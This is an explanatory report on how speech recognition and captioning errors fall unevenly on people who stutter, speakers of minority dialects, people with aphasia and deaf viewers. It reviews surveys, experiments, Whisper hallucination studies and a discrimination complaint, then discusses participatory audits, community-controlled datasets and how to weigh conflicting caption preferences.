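CrisperWhisper has a similar weakness, according to *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026). The model correctly transcribed 93% of filled pauses such as "um", but only 30% to 56% of disfluencies within or between single words, such as partly repeated words. A person who stutters could switch on a verbatim setting and get a transcript that includes the "ums" everyone produces but gets much of the stutter wrong.

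Commercial dictation services have begun to offer a choice of transcript style, including Gemini's Smart setting and a similar one from ElevenLabs. Mei and colleagues note that many of the services they tested in 2023 had no such option, and that most users get the default. The option helps only people who can change the settings. The man phoning the clinic can't, so the clinic or its software supplier decides whether his stutter appears in the message.

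## How do recognition errors affect the people misheard?

Recognition errors can make speakers feel worse about how they talk and can lower other people's opinion of them. There is experimental evidence for both effects. The evidence that errors also lead people to change their speech or give up on voice technology comes from their own reports.

In one survey, an anonymous respondent on the Gulf Coast said that Siri calls the wrong person when asked to call friends whose names have Black cultural roots. Word error rate (WER) would count each mistake as a wrong word or two, but it doesn't measure how the mistakes affect the person misheard.

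### Frustration, extra effort and self-blame

Liang and Wassink (2026) report that survey in *This Wasn't Made for Me*. Between July 2023 and August 2025, they questioned 215 people in four places: mainly Black speakers in Atlanta, Black and French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean Hispanic and Black speakers in Miami Beach, and Native Americans in Tucson. All regularly used voice technology and described themselves as speakers of underrepresented dialects. The table gives the share who chose each answer.

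| | Atlanta (86) | Gulf Coast (61) | Miami Beach (43) | Tucson (25) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion | 44% | 52% | 63% | 72% | 53% |
| Software takes words out of context | 37% | 48% | 70% | 76% | 51% |
| Physical effort | 28% | 38% | 40% | 60% | 37% |
| Self-conscious about speech | 17% | 36% | 26% | 44% | 27% |
| Stop using the technology when it fails | 48% | 36% | 56% | 80% | 50% |

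Liang and Wassink take the last answer to mean giving up voice technology completely. But all the participants were regular users, so many probably meant that they abandoned one product or one attempt.

When software misunderstood them, 83% of participants repeated themselves. The questionnaire used outside Atlanta had more detailed options, and there 73% spoke louder, 71% slowed down and 60% changed their wording. One Gulf Coast participant said of Siri, "I put on my white voice when I use it". If a speaker's third attempt succeeds, its transcript may be perfect, and an evaluator who scores only that transcript will miss the effort it took.

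Participants described frustration, annoyance and inadequacy. "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language," said one in Atlanta. Many blamed themselves even though they knew developers hadn't built the software for people like them. A Navajo speaker in Tucson always wondered "what am I doing wrong", yet also said the failure was not really the user's fault. Others blamed the software, including a Gulf Coast participant who thought it needed a better database of how people talk. Liang and Wassink noticed the most self-blame on the Gulf Coast, but they illustrate it with quotations and do not count how many people expressed it.

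The survey had no comparison group of mainstream English speakers, who also get annoyed with voice assistants, and Liang and Wassink didn't measure how often the software misheard each participant. Their results show what the participants experience, but not how much of it is due to their dialect.

### The same errors affect Black and white users differently

*Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (Wenzel et al., 2023) reports an experiment with a comparison group. Wenzel and colleagues recruited 54 Black and 54 white regular users of voice technology through Craigslist pages for five American cities and told them they were testing a new voice assistant. In fact, a researcher on Zoom played scripted replies in a synthetic voice.

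Each participant made 14 requests, including three for practice. Half of them, chosen at random, got five faulty replies. For example, the assistant played Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's, and set a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30. The other half got only one faulty reply.

In a study by Wenzel and colleagues, Black participants who got five faulty replies were more self-conscious than those who got one, and reported fewer positive emotions, lower self-esteem and a lower opinion of the social groups they belonged to. The number of errors hardly affected White participants' answers, although their self-esteem also seemed to fall by a smaller amount. The researchers had also predicted more anxiety among Black participants, but they don't mention any in their summary of the results.

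Participants reported these feelings on standard psychological questionnaires. But because the researchers assigned the faulty replies at random, the errors very likely caused the differences within each group. The reason the two groups reacted differently is less certain. Wenzel and colleagues argue that Black users experience the errors as microaggressions, small slights that remind people of stereotypes about their group. Black participants may also have had more trouble with voice assistants before. Everyone answered right after a short session, so the experiment can't show lasting harm.

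The researchers based the higher error rate on the average WER of 35% for Black speakers in the 2020 test of five commercial recognizers. But their rate was a share of failed requests, while WER measures word errors. An assistant can mishear several words and still set the right timer, or mishear only "thirty" and set the wrong one. The experiment therefore shows the effect of five failed requests, not of a 35% WER.

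### Bad subtitles lower viewers' opinion of the speaker

Errors can also hurt a speaker who never sees them. For *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed 207 people in the United States one-minute clips of talks by South Asian entrepreneurs. The researchers used AI to replace each speaker's voice with an American-accented or Indian-accented one, keeping his face and words the same.

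Each viewer watched one clip with accurate subtitles and another with faulty ones. The faulty subtitles came from Google Meet, the least accurate of seven services on these clips, with an average word error rate of 31%. The table gives average ratings out of five.

| What viewers rated | Accurate subtitles | Faulty subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, American accent | 3.88 | 3.43 |
| Speaker, Indian accent | 3.98 | 3.48 |
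| Content, American accent | 4.26 | 3.80 |
| Content, Indian accent | 4.21 | 3.87 |

Viewers who saw faulty subtitles found the speaker less clear and less knowledgeable, even though they could hear him. The researchers checked that the sound was on by asking about noises in the clips. A deaf viewer who had only the text might judge him more harshly, or might be quicker to blame the software. The study did not test deaf viewers or ask anyone whom they blamed.

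The errors harmed speakers about equally with either accent. But the accents may have been too similar to reveal a difference, since the AI-generated American voices probably kept traces of the original Indian ones. The results also don't rule out a difference between the accents of up to about a quarter of a point in either direction.

An earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) found that subtitle errors did not affect viewers' opinion of the speaker. It compared different speakers, and Kadoma and colleagues suggest that differences in the speakers' appearance and delivery hid the effect. This explanation is plausible, and the newer study is better designed, but the results conflict, so a repeat would be worthwhile.

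### Invented sentences

A hallucination can do more damage than a misheard word because it attributes something to a speaker that they never said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper on interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia. They ran 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long, through Whisper in April and May 2023. They looked for transcripts that differed between the two runs and were longer than what the speaker had said. They read these and confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4% of the total. Their method missed any hallucination that was identical in both runs.

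In one segment, a speaker was describing a boy taking an umbrella. Whisper added several invented sentences, including a claim that he "killed a number of people". The researchers judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful, and some fell into more than one category:

- 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes about groups of people.
- 13% invented names, relationships or health conditions.
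- 8% imitated video presenters, thanked viewers or sent readers to websites.

Segments from people with aphasia had hallucinations 1.7% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the other speakers. That is rare for a single sentence but not for a conversation. If hallucinations occurred at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in 100 segments, or about 26 minutes of recording, would be:

1 − (1 − 0.017)¹⁰⁰ = 82%

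Long pauses partly explain the hallucinations. On average, 41% of each segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for other speakers. Whisper was more likely to hallucinate on recordings with more silence, perhaps because it turned background noise into text.

Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and found no comparable hallucinations. This test favoured Whisper's rivals, because the researchers had chosen segments where Whisper had failed. The later audit by Mei and colleagues avoided that problem by testing all six companies' services on a full set of interviews. Again, only Whisper hallucinated, and 53 of the 56 confirmed cases came from speakers with aphasia. Yet after the researchers adjusted for differences between speakers and recordings, Whisper had the third-lowest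 WER of the six, lower than three services that did not hallucinate.

These results describe software from 2023. By December of that year, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced hallucinations. Chance explains little of the improvement, since 125 of the 187 had produced hallucinations in both April and May. The developers of CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, tested it on the same recordings. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports no harmful hallucinations, though the model got stuck repeating itself on ten recordings.

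Whisper large-v3 still hallucinates. In tests by Ginjala and colleagues, it inserted many unspoken words into transcripts of Indian-accented speech, while five newer models that use a large language model inserted far fewer. Recordings without speech are especially difficult. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of them. Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.9% on another set in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). They reduced it to 27.3% by finding patterns in the model's internal activity that accompanied hallucinations and adjusting them. Because these recordings contain no speech, the rates don't show how often current systems invent text when people with aphasia speak.

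### A deaf applicant's video interview

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint on behalf of D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman who was denied a promotion. It alleges disability and race discrimination by her employer, the software company Intuit, and by HireVue, which supplied the video interview platform. The ACLU filed it with Colorado's civil rights agency and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), according to Fisher Phillips' *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*.

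D.K. had worked for Intuit in seasonal roles since 2019 and received good feedback and a bonus every year, according to Public Justice, a legal organisation that represents her. In 2024 her supervisor encouraged her to apply to be a seasonal manager. She asked for human captioning in the interview. In her account for the ACLU of Florida, she says that Intuit refused because HireVue had built-in subtitles. Some of the content had no subtitles, so she had to rely on her browser's automatic captions, which were full of errors. Intuit rejected her and advised her in its feedback to "practice active listening".

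Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025) reports that the complaint also alleges the platform could not accurately transcribe D.K.'s speech. D.K. saw for herself that the subtitles were missing, but applicants don't normally see how software transcribes or scores their answers. Law and the Workplace's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025) notes that the complaint makes some claims "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for things a complainant believes but does not know first-hand.

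Both companies have denied the allegations, and HireVue has said that Intuit did not use its AI assessment in this interview. If so, a bad transcript could not have lowered an automated score, but the complaint about captions would be unaffected. A charge is a request for the agencies to investigate and does not establish discrimination. The EEOC keeps its investigations confidential, so the outcome may not become public unless someone involved announces it or the case goes to court.

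### Would equal error rates remove the harm?

Equal error rates would probably even out the harm to speakers' reputations, because the same errors lowered ratings about equally for both accents in the subtitle experiment. People with nonstandard accents currently tend to get more errors in job interviews and meetings, and they would lose less from bad subtitles there if error rates were equal.

For psychological harm, it matters whether the shared error rate is high or low. Participants in the voice assistant experiment gave it these average ratings, where higher is better:

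| | One faulty reply | Five faulty replies |
|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 5.30 | 4.46 |
| White participants | 4.77 | 5.06 |

When Black and white participants both faced five errors, Black participants rated the assistant 0.60 points lower than white participants did, but when both faced one error, Black participants rated it 0.53 points higher. An assistant that makes many errors for everyone would therefore still leave Black users worse off, while one that makes few errors for everyone might not. This is a single measure in one small experiment, but it is a reason to reduce errors for the worst-served group instead of only closing the gap between groups.

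Developers can also make errors less hurtful. Wenzel and colleagues cite research in which users reacted better when an assistant admitted its mistake than when it only said, "Sorry, I didn't get that". Such an admission might help people who blame themselves for the error, although the research did not compare racial groups.

Two groups could have the same word error rate (WER) even if one group's errors were mostly harmless slips and the other's included hallucinated false claims about their health. A reader can work out that "orchestra violence" means "orchestra violins", as Koenecke and colleagues point out, but may have no reason to doubt a fluent invented sentence.

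Error rates can also be equal even when some people work harder to be understood. If the participant who puts on a "white voice" for Siri did the same in a test, the recognizer might appear to work equally well for everyone. To detect this effort, evaluators would need to test people's everyday speech and count how often speakers have to repeat themselves.

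## How can affected users take part in evaluation?

Affected users can supply recordings, rate a system's output, help design the test, help interpret the results, or decide whether anyone should use the system. Evaluation becomes participatory when they do more than supply data. The table shows which of the five choices behind a score they can make in each role.

| What users do | Choices that can pass to them |
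|---|---|
| Supply recordings | Part of the choice of speakers, since people can volunteer or stay away |
| Rate outputs | The weighting of errors, if someone uses the ratings to set it |
| Design the test | The task, the reference transcript and the speakers |
| Interpret the results | The weighting of errors, and some say in the pass mark |
| Accept or reject the system | The pass mark |

In practice, users often get less than this. People who supply recordings can't make a developer use them. Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* that Meta left non-binary speakers out of its Fair-Speech dataset because it had too few utterances from them. Ratings also matter only if someone acts on them. Viewers in the 2026 Gallaudet study exposed weaknesses in three caption metrics, but those metrics still weight errors the same way.

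Giving users the final say over a system doesn't guarantee them influence over how it is tested. If a company's deaf employees can veto its captioning software, they decide how good the captions must be. But if the vendor designed the test, they have to base that decision on the vendor's evidence.

### A participatory audit, step by step

In *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) propose an audit that gives users most of these roles. The audit checks for three kinds of harm: wrong text, plausible text with the wrong meaning, and loss of trust. They have not yet tried it.

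Suppose a clinic wants software to turn patients' phone messages into text for its nurses, and many of the patients speak African American English. The audit would have five steps:

1. The auditors describe the setting, the callers and the damage an error could do. A garbled message could delay treatment, so the risk here is high.
2. Patients write or approve the test messages. These include ordinary requests, medical terms, idioms and switches between dialects, as well as cases in which the software should decline to transcribe.
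3. The clinic appoints a panel of fluent speakers of the dialect, a nurse as the local expert, and an engineer to calculate the WER.
4. The panel sorts the failures by type. For each message, patients judge whether the text is accurate, whether it keeps the caller's meaning, and whether they would trust the phone line afterwards.
5. Patients on the panel settle disagreements, record their reasons and rank the failures for repair.

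Cunningham and colleagues recommend that auditors assess trust through questionnaires and behaviour, such as abandoned calls and repeated corrections, rather than infer it from accuracy.

In this example, the panel tests 200 messages containing 2,000 words and finds three common failures:

| Failure | Word errors | Messages with changed meaning | Messages that lowered trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops short words such as "the" | 90 | 0 | 1 |
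| Misspells names | 30 | 3 | 20 |
| Changes "be" to "is" | 12 | 12 | 9 |

In African American English, "My son be wheezing" means that he wheezes regularly. If the software writes "My son is wheezing", the nurse will think he is wheezing now. She may treat a recurring problem as a single attack and find nothing wrong when she calls back the next day.

The WER is 132/2,000, or 6.6%. An engineer trying to lower it would start with the short words, which would reduce it to 2.1% without correcting the meaning of any message. The panel ranks "be" first, names second and short words last. Fixing "be" lowers the WER only to 6.0%, but it corrects 12 of the 15 messages whose meaning had changed. Those 12 errors would not count towards the WER if the reference transcript were in standard English.

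An outside linguist could also have spotted the problem with "be". It is still unknown whether panels like this one would usually rank failures differently from outside experts, and Cunningham and colleagues list this as a question for future studies. They also want developers to log repairs and then repeat the audit. Otherwise, a developer could accept the panel's list and still fix the short words first.

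### What the Gallaudet focus group decided

At Gallaudet, users influenced the test before it began. According to Thompson and colleagues, a preliminary focus group helped decide the types of programme, the number and length of the clips, the video player's controls and the wording of the questions. The group also suggested the practice video in ASL that opened the survey, which the researchers say made the instructions much clearer.

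Deaf and hard of hearing members of the team translated the questions into ASL. The team also had a five-minute video call with each person who signed up online, in whatever language they preferred, to check their identity, their eligibility and, if they had said they used ASL, their signing.

Other decisions stayed with professionals. A captioning company wrote the reference transcripts, and two certified assessors corrected them. The researchers chose the clips and excluded any with divisive political or religious content. This spared participants some unpleasant viewing, but the study can't show how well the metrics work for political debates, where a wrong word may matter a great deal.

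The focus group changed the study but has not yet affected the captions viewers see, because broadcasters and the FCC still decide which captions are acceptable.

### Who controls the recordings?

StammerTalk, an online community of Chinese-speaking people who stutter, created its own test material. In *I Want to Publicize My Stutter*, Li and Wu (2024) write that the idea came from a December 2022 chat between the community's leaders and one of the two researchers. Two leaders, Rong Gong and Lezhi Wang, then interviewed the speakers by video. Each session included a conversation about the speaker's life and a set of voice commands. Anyone who identified as a person who stutters could take part, whatever their age or the severity of their stutter.

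StammerTalk wanted verbatim transcripts so that speech recognizers would not automatically erase the stutter. Professional annotators who don't stutter wrote the transcripts, following guidelines that Gong revised over three trial rounds. The resulting dataset has 50 hours of speech from 72 people, according to *Our Collective Voices*. It was the first public dataset of stuttered Mandarin. Three of the 14 people who published it in *AS-70* (Gong, Xue and colleagues, 2024) belong to StammerTalk.

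The community therefore chose the speakers and the kind of reference transcript, and developers gained a new test. But its leaders made most of the decisions. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026), a companion paper to the audit by Sheppard and colleagues, points out that the core team designed the project without the people who contributed their voices. Developers who use the dataset can still choose their own metric and pass mark.

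Te Hiku Media, a Māori media organisation in the far north of New Zealand, controls its recordings and the speech recognizer it built from them. *Power to the People?* (2022), a critique of participatory AI, reports that in 2018 Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, te reo Māori, in ten days. Cleary (2024) reports in *Future-proofing te reo with data science* that Te Hiku also drew on decades of archived radio.

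People who contribute recordings keep ownership of them, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. Te Hiku has refused to hand the data to large companies and releases its tools under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which prohibits uses such as discrimination and surveillance. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, adds that the licence covers all outside partnerships and that Te Hiku expects every product to benefit Māori people.

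Te Hiku's recognizer is 92% accurate for te reo Māori and 82% for bilingual speech, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). These figures don't show whose speech was tested or which errors did the most harm, so a community-controlled tool still needs a detailed evaluation. But Te Hiku can decide how accurate a tool must be before releasing it.

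Te Hiku's approach has spread. *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022) describes a speech database developed in consultation with Te Hiku and placed under the same licence. New Zealand's government is funding Te Hiku's seven-year Papa Reo project, which aims to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own speech tools, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Keegan, a university researcher, has a synthetic Māori voice ready to use but is discussing its guardianship with three iwi (tribes) instead of releasing it publicly.

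A licence protects only the recordings it covers, so a company could still collect Māori speech elsewhere and build a recognizer that Te Hiku has no power to reject. Refusing to share data may also leave mainstream products less accurate for Māori speakers, which the community may or may not find acceptable.

### When speakers have reason to stay hidden

Identifying speakers from their recordings poses a particular risk to LGBTQ people, because a dataset that labels their voices could help someone build software that claims to detect who is gay or transgender. Sheppard and colleagues audited six datasets that researchers use to test speech systems and found that between 0% and 1.4% of speakers were outside the categories of male and female. Common Voice accepts recordings from anyone with a microphone, yet none of its 94,911 speakers had identified as transgender or non-binary, though some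 may have preferred not to say.

Researchers from the queer community have made two much smaller datasets. The Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech Corpus (MAGES) has 14 speakers, and anyone who wants the recordings must first meet the lead researcher to explain their plans. A Palette of Transmasculine Voices has 20 speakers. It is free to download, but only for clinical purposes such as voice coaching, so developers can't use it to test a recognizer.

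Sheppard and colleagues have not built a larger dataset. Their companion paper lists questions for a community that wants to build one: whom the project serves, who might be left out, what kind of speech to record, who may use the recordings, and how people can withdraw theirs. So far this work has produced a plan and better evidence of the gap, but no improvement in speech recognition.

StammerTalk's members wanted the public to hear them, while the MAGES researchers restrict access to protect their speakers. Both decisions make sense, so open access is a poor measure of whether a project treats its contributors well. It matters more that contributors understand the risk and can say no. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Govern With, Not For* that weak protection of contributors' rights discourages marginalized people from contributing, which would leave even fewer of their voices in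 the next test.

### Pairing each metric with an evaluation by users

Developers could publish users' evaluations next to their own, though few will hand over their data or products. Teleki and colleagues propose that researchers pair every aggregate metric with at least one evaluation in which affected people decide what counts as evidence, how to judge success and how to interpret the results. This evaluation could be a close study of a few very different people, including some whose combination of conditions is so unusual that no group average describes them.

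The public speech recognition leaderboard, for example, could show a model's average WER alongside a report by people who stutter. They might choose job interviews as the task and check whether the model waits through a silent block and lets the speaker choose to keep the stutter in the transcript. A model could rank first on the leaderboard and still fail both checks.

Under the proposal, developers would also routinely report how much a score changes with different voices and settings. They would build tools that let people test a model themselves, for instance by changing only the voice in a recording and comparing the transcripts. Teleki and colleagues argue that such tools resist value capture because they don't reduce the evaluation to one number.

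Pairing the two evaluations would cost little to start and would leave existing metrics in place. But Teleki and colleagues present it as an early idea and give no rule for what should happen when the two disagree. Buyers can sort a table by WER in a second, whereas a report on six people takes time to read. A company or public agency could give the users' evaluation more weight by refusing to buy any system that fails it.

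### Small and unrepresentative groups

A small group can find a problem without being able to measure how common it is. If a failure affects one user in ten, a random panel of 14 people has a 77% chance of including someone it affects (1 − 0.9¹⁴). If it affects one in a hundred, the chance is 13%. A small panel is therefore useful for finding common failures, but it can't reliably rule out rare ones.

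Surveying even three users can reveal something a standard test would miss. In *Lived Experiences of Power and Agency*, Hope, Francis and colleagues (2026) surveyed three non-binary people who use devices that speak for them. One had chosen a voice "based on intelligibility and not identity". An evaluator who measured only how well listeners understood that voice would have recorded a success. But a survey this small can't show how common that compromise is.

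Cunningham and colleagues accept small panels for a pilot, as long as the auditors report how many people and recordings they used. They want larger samples and confidence intervals before anyone claims a system is ready for use. If a language community is too small for that, they want researchers to make a narrower claim and leave the community in charge of settling disagreements.

Volunteers also tend to differ from the people they represent. Of the 55 StammerTalk contributors Li and Wu surveyed, 87% were under 35, and 84% had received therapy or other support for their stutter. An older person who has never met anyone else who stutters may want something different from speech recognition. The Gallaudet sample skewed towards signers and graduates, even though the team had travelled to events for older and working-class deaf people.

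Developers' own samples are hardly random either. Sheppard and colleagues note that Google recruited speakers for a dataset of English dialects partly through flyers inviting its staff and their friends and families. Unrepresentative volunteers are therefore a reason to recruit more widely and report which groups are missing, not to leave the decisions to developers, whose samples have the same problem.

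### Fraud and cost

Paid online surveys attract people who pretend to qualify, and AI can now fill in a survey in ways that are hard to detect. A few dozen impostors could have ruined the Gallaudet results. The video calls kept impostors out, but also raised the cost per person and deterred some genuine participants. People recruited at events could skip the call, yet many never completed the survey. Thompson and colleagues conclude that recruiting in person was too expensive to sustain.

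Identity checks are even harder for people who have reason to stay anonymous. A transgender speaker may not want to appear on video before a stranger, even if the researchers promise, as the Gallaudet team did, to keep no record of their identity. Community organisations that already know their members could vouch for them instead. Hope and colleagues recruited from a mailing list of people who had already agreed to hear about research. This also avoids having to start recruitment from scratch for each study, but researchers then keep hearing from the same people.

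### Unpaid work

StammerTalk's project was cheap because volunteers did much of the work. Speakers received 100 yuan, about $14, for a session of an hour or so. At that rate, 70 speakers would cost less than $1,000. But Gong and Wang also spent an hour on each interview, as well as planning the project, negotiating with partners and working out agreements that would satisfy Chinese, European and American law. StammerTalk had no formal budget or full-time staff, and a data company transcribed the recordings for free.

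The volunteers had their own reasons for taking part. Gong worked in speech technology and wanted experience running a whole project. Wang thought that listing the project on her résumé would make it easier to tell employers about her stutter. Of the 55 contributors, 49 gave the project's meaningfulness as a main reason for joining, and Li and Wu report that most enjoyed the sessions. However, Gong himself invited the contributors to the survey and paid them for answering it, so some may have withheld complaints.

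People can be glad to volunteer and still deserve payment, especially when others will use what they made. A community that relies on free labour also depends on members who can afford to work unpaid. As one alternative, Teleki and colleagues mention that the Mozilla Data Collective, the successor to Common Voice, lets communities charge for their data. Developers who want users to design tests and interpret results could pay them as they pay other experts.

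### Consultation without power

A developer can consult users without acting on what they say. Cunningham and colleagues warn of "community-washing", in which an organisation uses people's participation to make a product look legitimate. They also warn that a few representatives may come to speak for everyone, and that researchers may take recordings without giving people a way to withdraw them or a share of the benefits.

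The Canadian caption users who helped to test NER had influence but could not make the final decisions, since the regulator could still reject their working group's request for a report on every failing programme.

A simple check on users' influence is to ask what they could have stopped. The Gallaudet focus group limited the number of questions per clip. StammerTalk could have kept its recordings private. In the clinic example, the patients can rank the failures, but they can't stop the clinic from switching the software on unless it has agreed to wait for the repairs. Cunningham and colleagues want communities to help decide whether a system goes into use and under what conditions. They also defend a community's right not to have some speech recognized, for reasons such as privacy or cultural custom. Communities would need a contract, a law or control of the data to enforce either of these.

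### Can anyone stand in for affected users?

Clinicians, hearing raters and software are easier to recruit than affected users, but the evidence suggests that none of these is a full replacement.

Tang and colleagues compared the original annotators' labels for 2,621 podcast clips of stuttered speech with revised labels by Sridhar, a researcher who stutters. For each feature, the table shows the number of clips in which only the original annotators or only Sridhar marked it.

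| Feature | Only the original annotators | Only the researcher who stutters |
|---|---|---|
| Prolonged sound | 288 | 35 |
| Block | 251 | 67 |
| Filler such as "um" | 193 | 85 |
| Repeated sound | 119 | 110 |
| Repeated word | 88 | 55 |

In 73% of these disagreements, the original annotators had marked something that the researcher had not. They often took ordinary pauses and drawn-out words for stuttering. Outsiders can also miss a stutter that the speaker is hiding. One participant, who stutters himself, said he could tell when someone had swapped a difficult word for an easier one, because they paused where other speakers wouldn't.

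One weakness of the comparison is that it sets one person's labels against the majority view of three others. Some of the differences may be personal, and people who stutter also disagreed with one another when they labelled the same recordings. But disagreements about repeated sounds, which are easy to hear, were split almost equally in each direction, while the lopsided disagreements were about features that depend on what the speaker was trying to do. One would expect this pattern if experience of stuttering helps with labelling.

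Trained clinicians can also disagree about what they hear. Tang and colleagues asked two speech-language pathologists, one of whom stutters, to label the same recordings. One marked a prolonged sound in "working" where the other heard nothing unusual. Two people are too few to show whether clinicians do better or worse than other listeners. But in the survey of both groups, pathologists and people who stutter tended to want different kinds of transcripts, which is a clearer reason not to let pathologists choose the reference transcript.

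Hearing raters would be a poor choice for comparing automatic captions with broadcast ones or for setting a limit on delay. In a study at Gallaudet, hearing participants preferred automatic captions more strongly than deaf participants did, and delay seemed to bother them more. Those hearing participants used captions regularly, so hearing raters who never use them might differ even more.

Professional assessors cannot replace viewers either, because the NER assessors rated automatic captions more harshly than the Gallaudet viewers did. Software trained to reproduce assessors' scores, such as NER Buddy, will probably also rate them more harshly than viewers do.

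Other researchers have tried to simulate deaf and hard of hearing viewers by training models on their ratings of captions. Thompson and colleagues judge that these models don't yet work well enough beyond the material they were built on. Emotion recognition has a similar problem. Teleki and colleagues cite research in which models trained on outsiders' labels did poorly at predicting the emotions people themselves reported.

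Simulated speakers raise the same doubts. LibriStutter, a widely used dataset, adds artificial stutters to fluent audiobook readings. Li and Wu argue that such recordings can't capture how varied real stuttering is. A recognizer could learn to handle the artificial repetitions and still cut off a caller during a silent block.

Stand-ins for users, such as language models, are most useful for tasks on which users have already checked them. If a language model matches a panel of deaf viewers in judging which of 200 caption errors change the meaning, a broadcaster could use the model to screen thousands more and send the doubtful cases to the panel. The broadcaster would need to repeat the check whenever the captioning software changed, because new software may make kinds of errors that the panel has never judged.

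## Whose preferences should count when users disagree?

When people can each have their own captions, each person's preference should count, as long as everyone starts from accurate and timely text. The choice is harder when one person's preference affects someone else, such as when several people share a screen or when a speaker objects to how the captions represent her. Putting affected users in charge doesn't avoid these cases, because those users also disagree.

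### Conflicts between readers

In *Choices?* (2025), May, Clemens and colleagues surveyed 168 DHH people in the United States about captions for sound effects, music, speakers' names and tone of voice. 57% wanted captions for sound effects that matter to the story or set the mood, 14% for all sound effects, and 9% only for those that aren't obvious from the picture. In interviews, some viewers wanted music captions to convey the mood. Others found that patronising and wanted a plain description of the music so that they could judge the mood for themselves.

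The researchers worked out what would happen if captioners followed the most popular answer to each question. No participant would get everything they wanted, and more than half would have fewer than half of their preferences met. This is partly because each question is decided separately. If half the participants had chosen the popular answer to each of the eight questions, and answers to different questions were unrelated, the chance of one person matching all eight would be (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256.

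Sorting viewers into types doesn't solve the problem. When May and colleagues used software to look for clusters of similar viewers, the best grouping scored 0.09 on a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means clearly separate ones. The method suits measurements better than multiple-choice answers, so it may have missed some patterns. Preferences did vary on average by hearing technology, with 28% of cochlear implant users wanting every sound effect captioned, compared with 11% of hearing aid users. But captioning every sound effect for all implant users would still go against the preferences of 72% of them.

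### Conflicts between readers and speakers

Suppose a manager who stutters addresses a staff meeting, and a deaf colleague reads the captions. She wants the captions to leave out her repetitions, but he wants every word his hearing colleagues hear. People who stutter tend to find clean transcripts more useful, and many deaf viewers prefer verbatim captions.

Teleki and colleagues suggest a test for people who speak through a device that could also help here. The speaker reports what she meant to convey, her listeners report what they understood, and evaluators examine the difference using criteria she sets. In the meeting, this might show that the clean captions give her colleague all the information he needs, but he could still object to getting less than everyone else in the room.

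People who make films and programmes also care how captions represent their work. In *CapTune*, Huang, de Lacerda Pataca and colleagues (2025) tested software that rewrites sound captions to suit each viewer. It changed "[Anna exhales]" to "[Anna exhales with a sigh of relief]". One caption creator objected that the new version was too specific and might remove the scene's emotional ambiguity.

### Conflicts between preference and understanding

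The captions a viewer likes best may not be the easiest to understand. *The effects of text editing and subtitle presentation rate on the comprehension* (2017) reports an eye-tracking experiment with 44 deaf, 33 hard of hearing and 60 hearing adults in Poland. The researchers compared verbatim subtitles with shortened ones, shown at 12 and 15 characters a second, and found no benefit from shortening the text. So viewers who ask for shorter subtitles may find them more comfortable without understanding more.

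The answer may be different for children. *Subtitling for d/Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Children* found experimental support for some of the usual advice on simplifying subtitles for young DHH viewers, so a rule based on what adults prefer, or even understand, could serve children badly.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel points out that an AI system could follow a person's instructions, her actual preferences, the preferences she would have if well informed, or her interests, and these can conflict. If a viewer chooses verbatim captions for an evacuation warning but can't follow the route they describe, the broadcaster has good reason to offer a simpler version as well. When she watches a comedy, the purpose is her enjoyment, so her preference should normally win. She may also want the same words that hearing viewers get as a matter of equality, and a comprehension test can't show that she is wrong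 to want that, even if edited text would be easier to read.

### Comparing decision rules

Suppose a broadcaster has to choose between two caption styles. On a seven-point scale, 60% of users rate style A at 6 and the other 40% rate it at 3. Everyone rates style B at 4.5. The choice depends on the rule:

| Rule | Ratings | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | A: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8; B: 4.5 | A |
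| Best result for the worst-off group | A: 3; B: 4.5 | B |
| At least 4 for every group, then the highest average | A fails the minimum | B |
| Each user chooses | 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 5.4 | A for 60%, B for 40% |
| Users deliberate | Ratings may change | A, B or a new style |

Averaging the ratings gives everyone equal weight and produces the most satisfaction overall, if a 6 means the same to every user. But it lets the majority's gain outweigh the minority's loss. It also makes the choice depend on who answers the survey, so a broadcaster could change the winner by recruiting different people. With these ratings, A has the higher average whenever more than half the sample prefers it. If the survey reached too few of those people and they made up only 45% of the sample, A's average would fall to 4.35 and B would win.

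The philosopher John Rawls argued that inequalities in wealth and power are fair only if they benefit the worst off. A similar rule for captions would protect people who have no other way to follow a programme. However, low ratings don't always indicate the greatest need. A viewer who hears most of the dialogue might rate a style at 3 because she hates the font, while a deaf viewer who depends on the text rates it at 4.5. The rule therefore works better if the broadcaster defines the worst-off viewers by how much they depend on captions. The rule can also demand a large sacrifice from many people for a tiny gain to a few.

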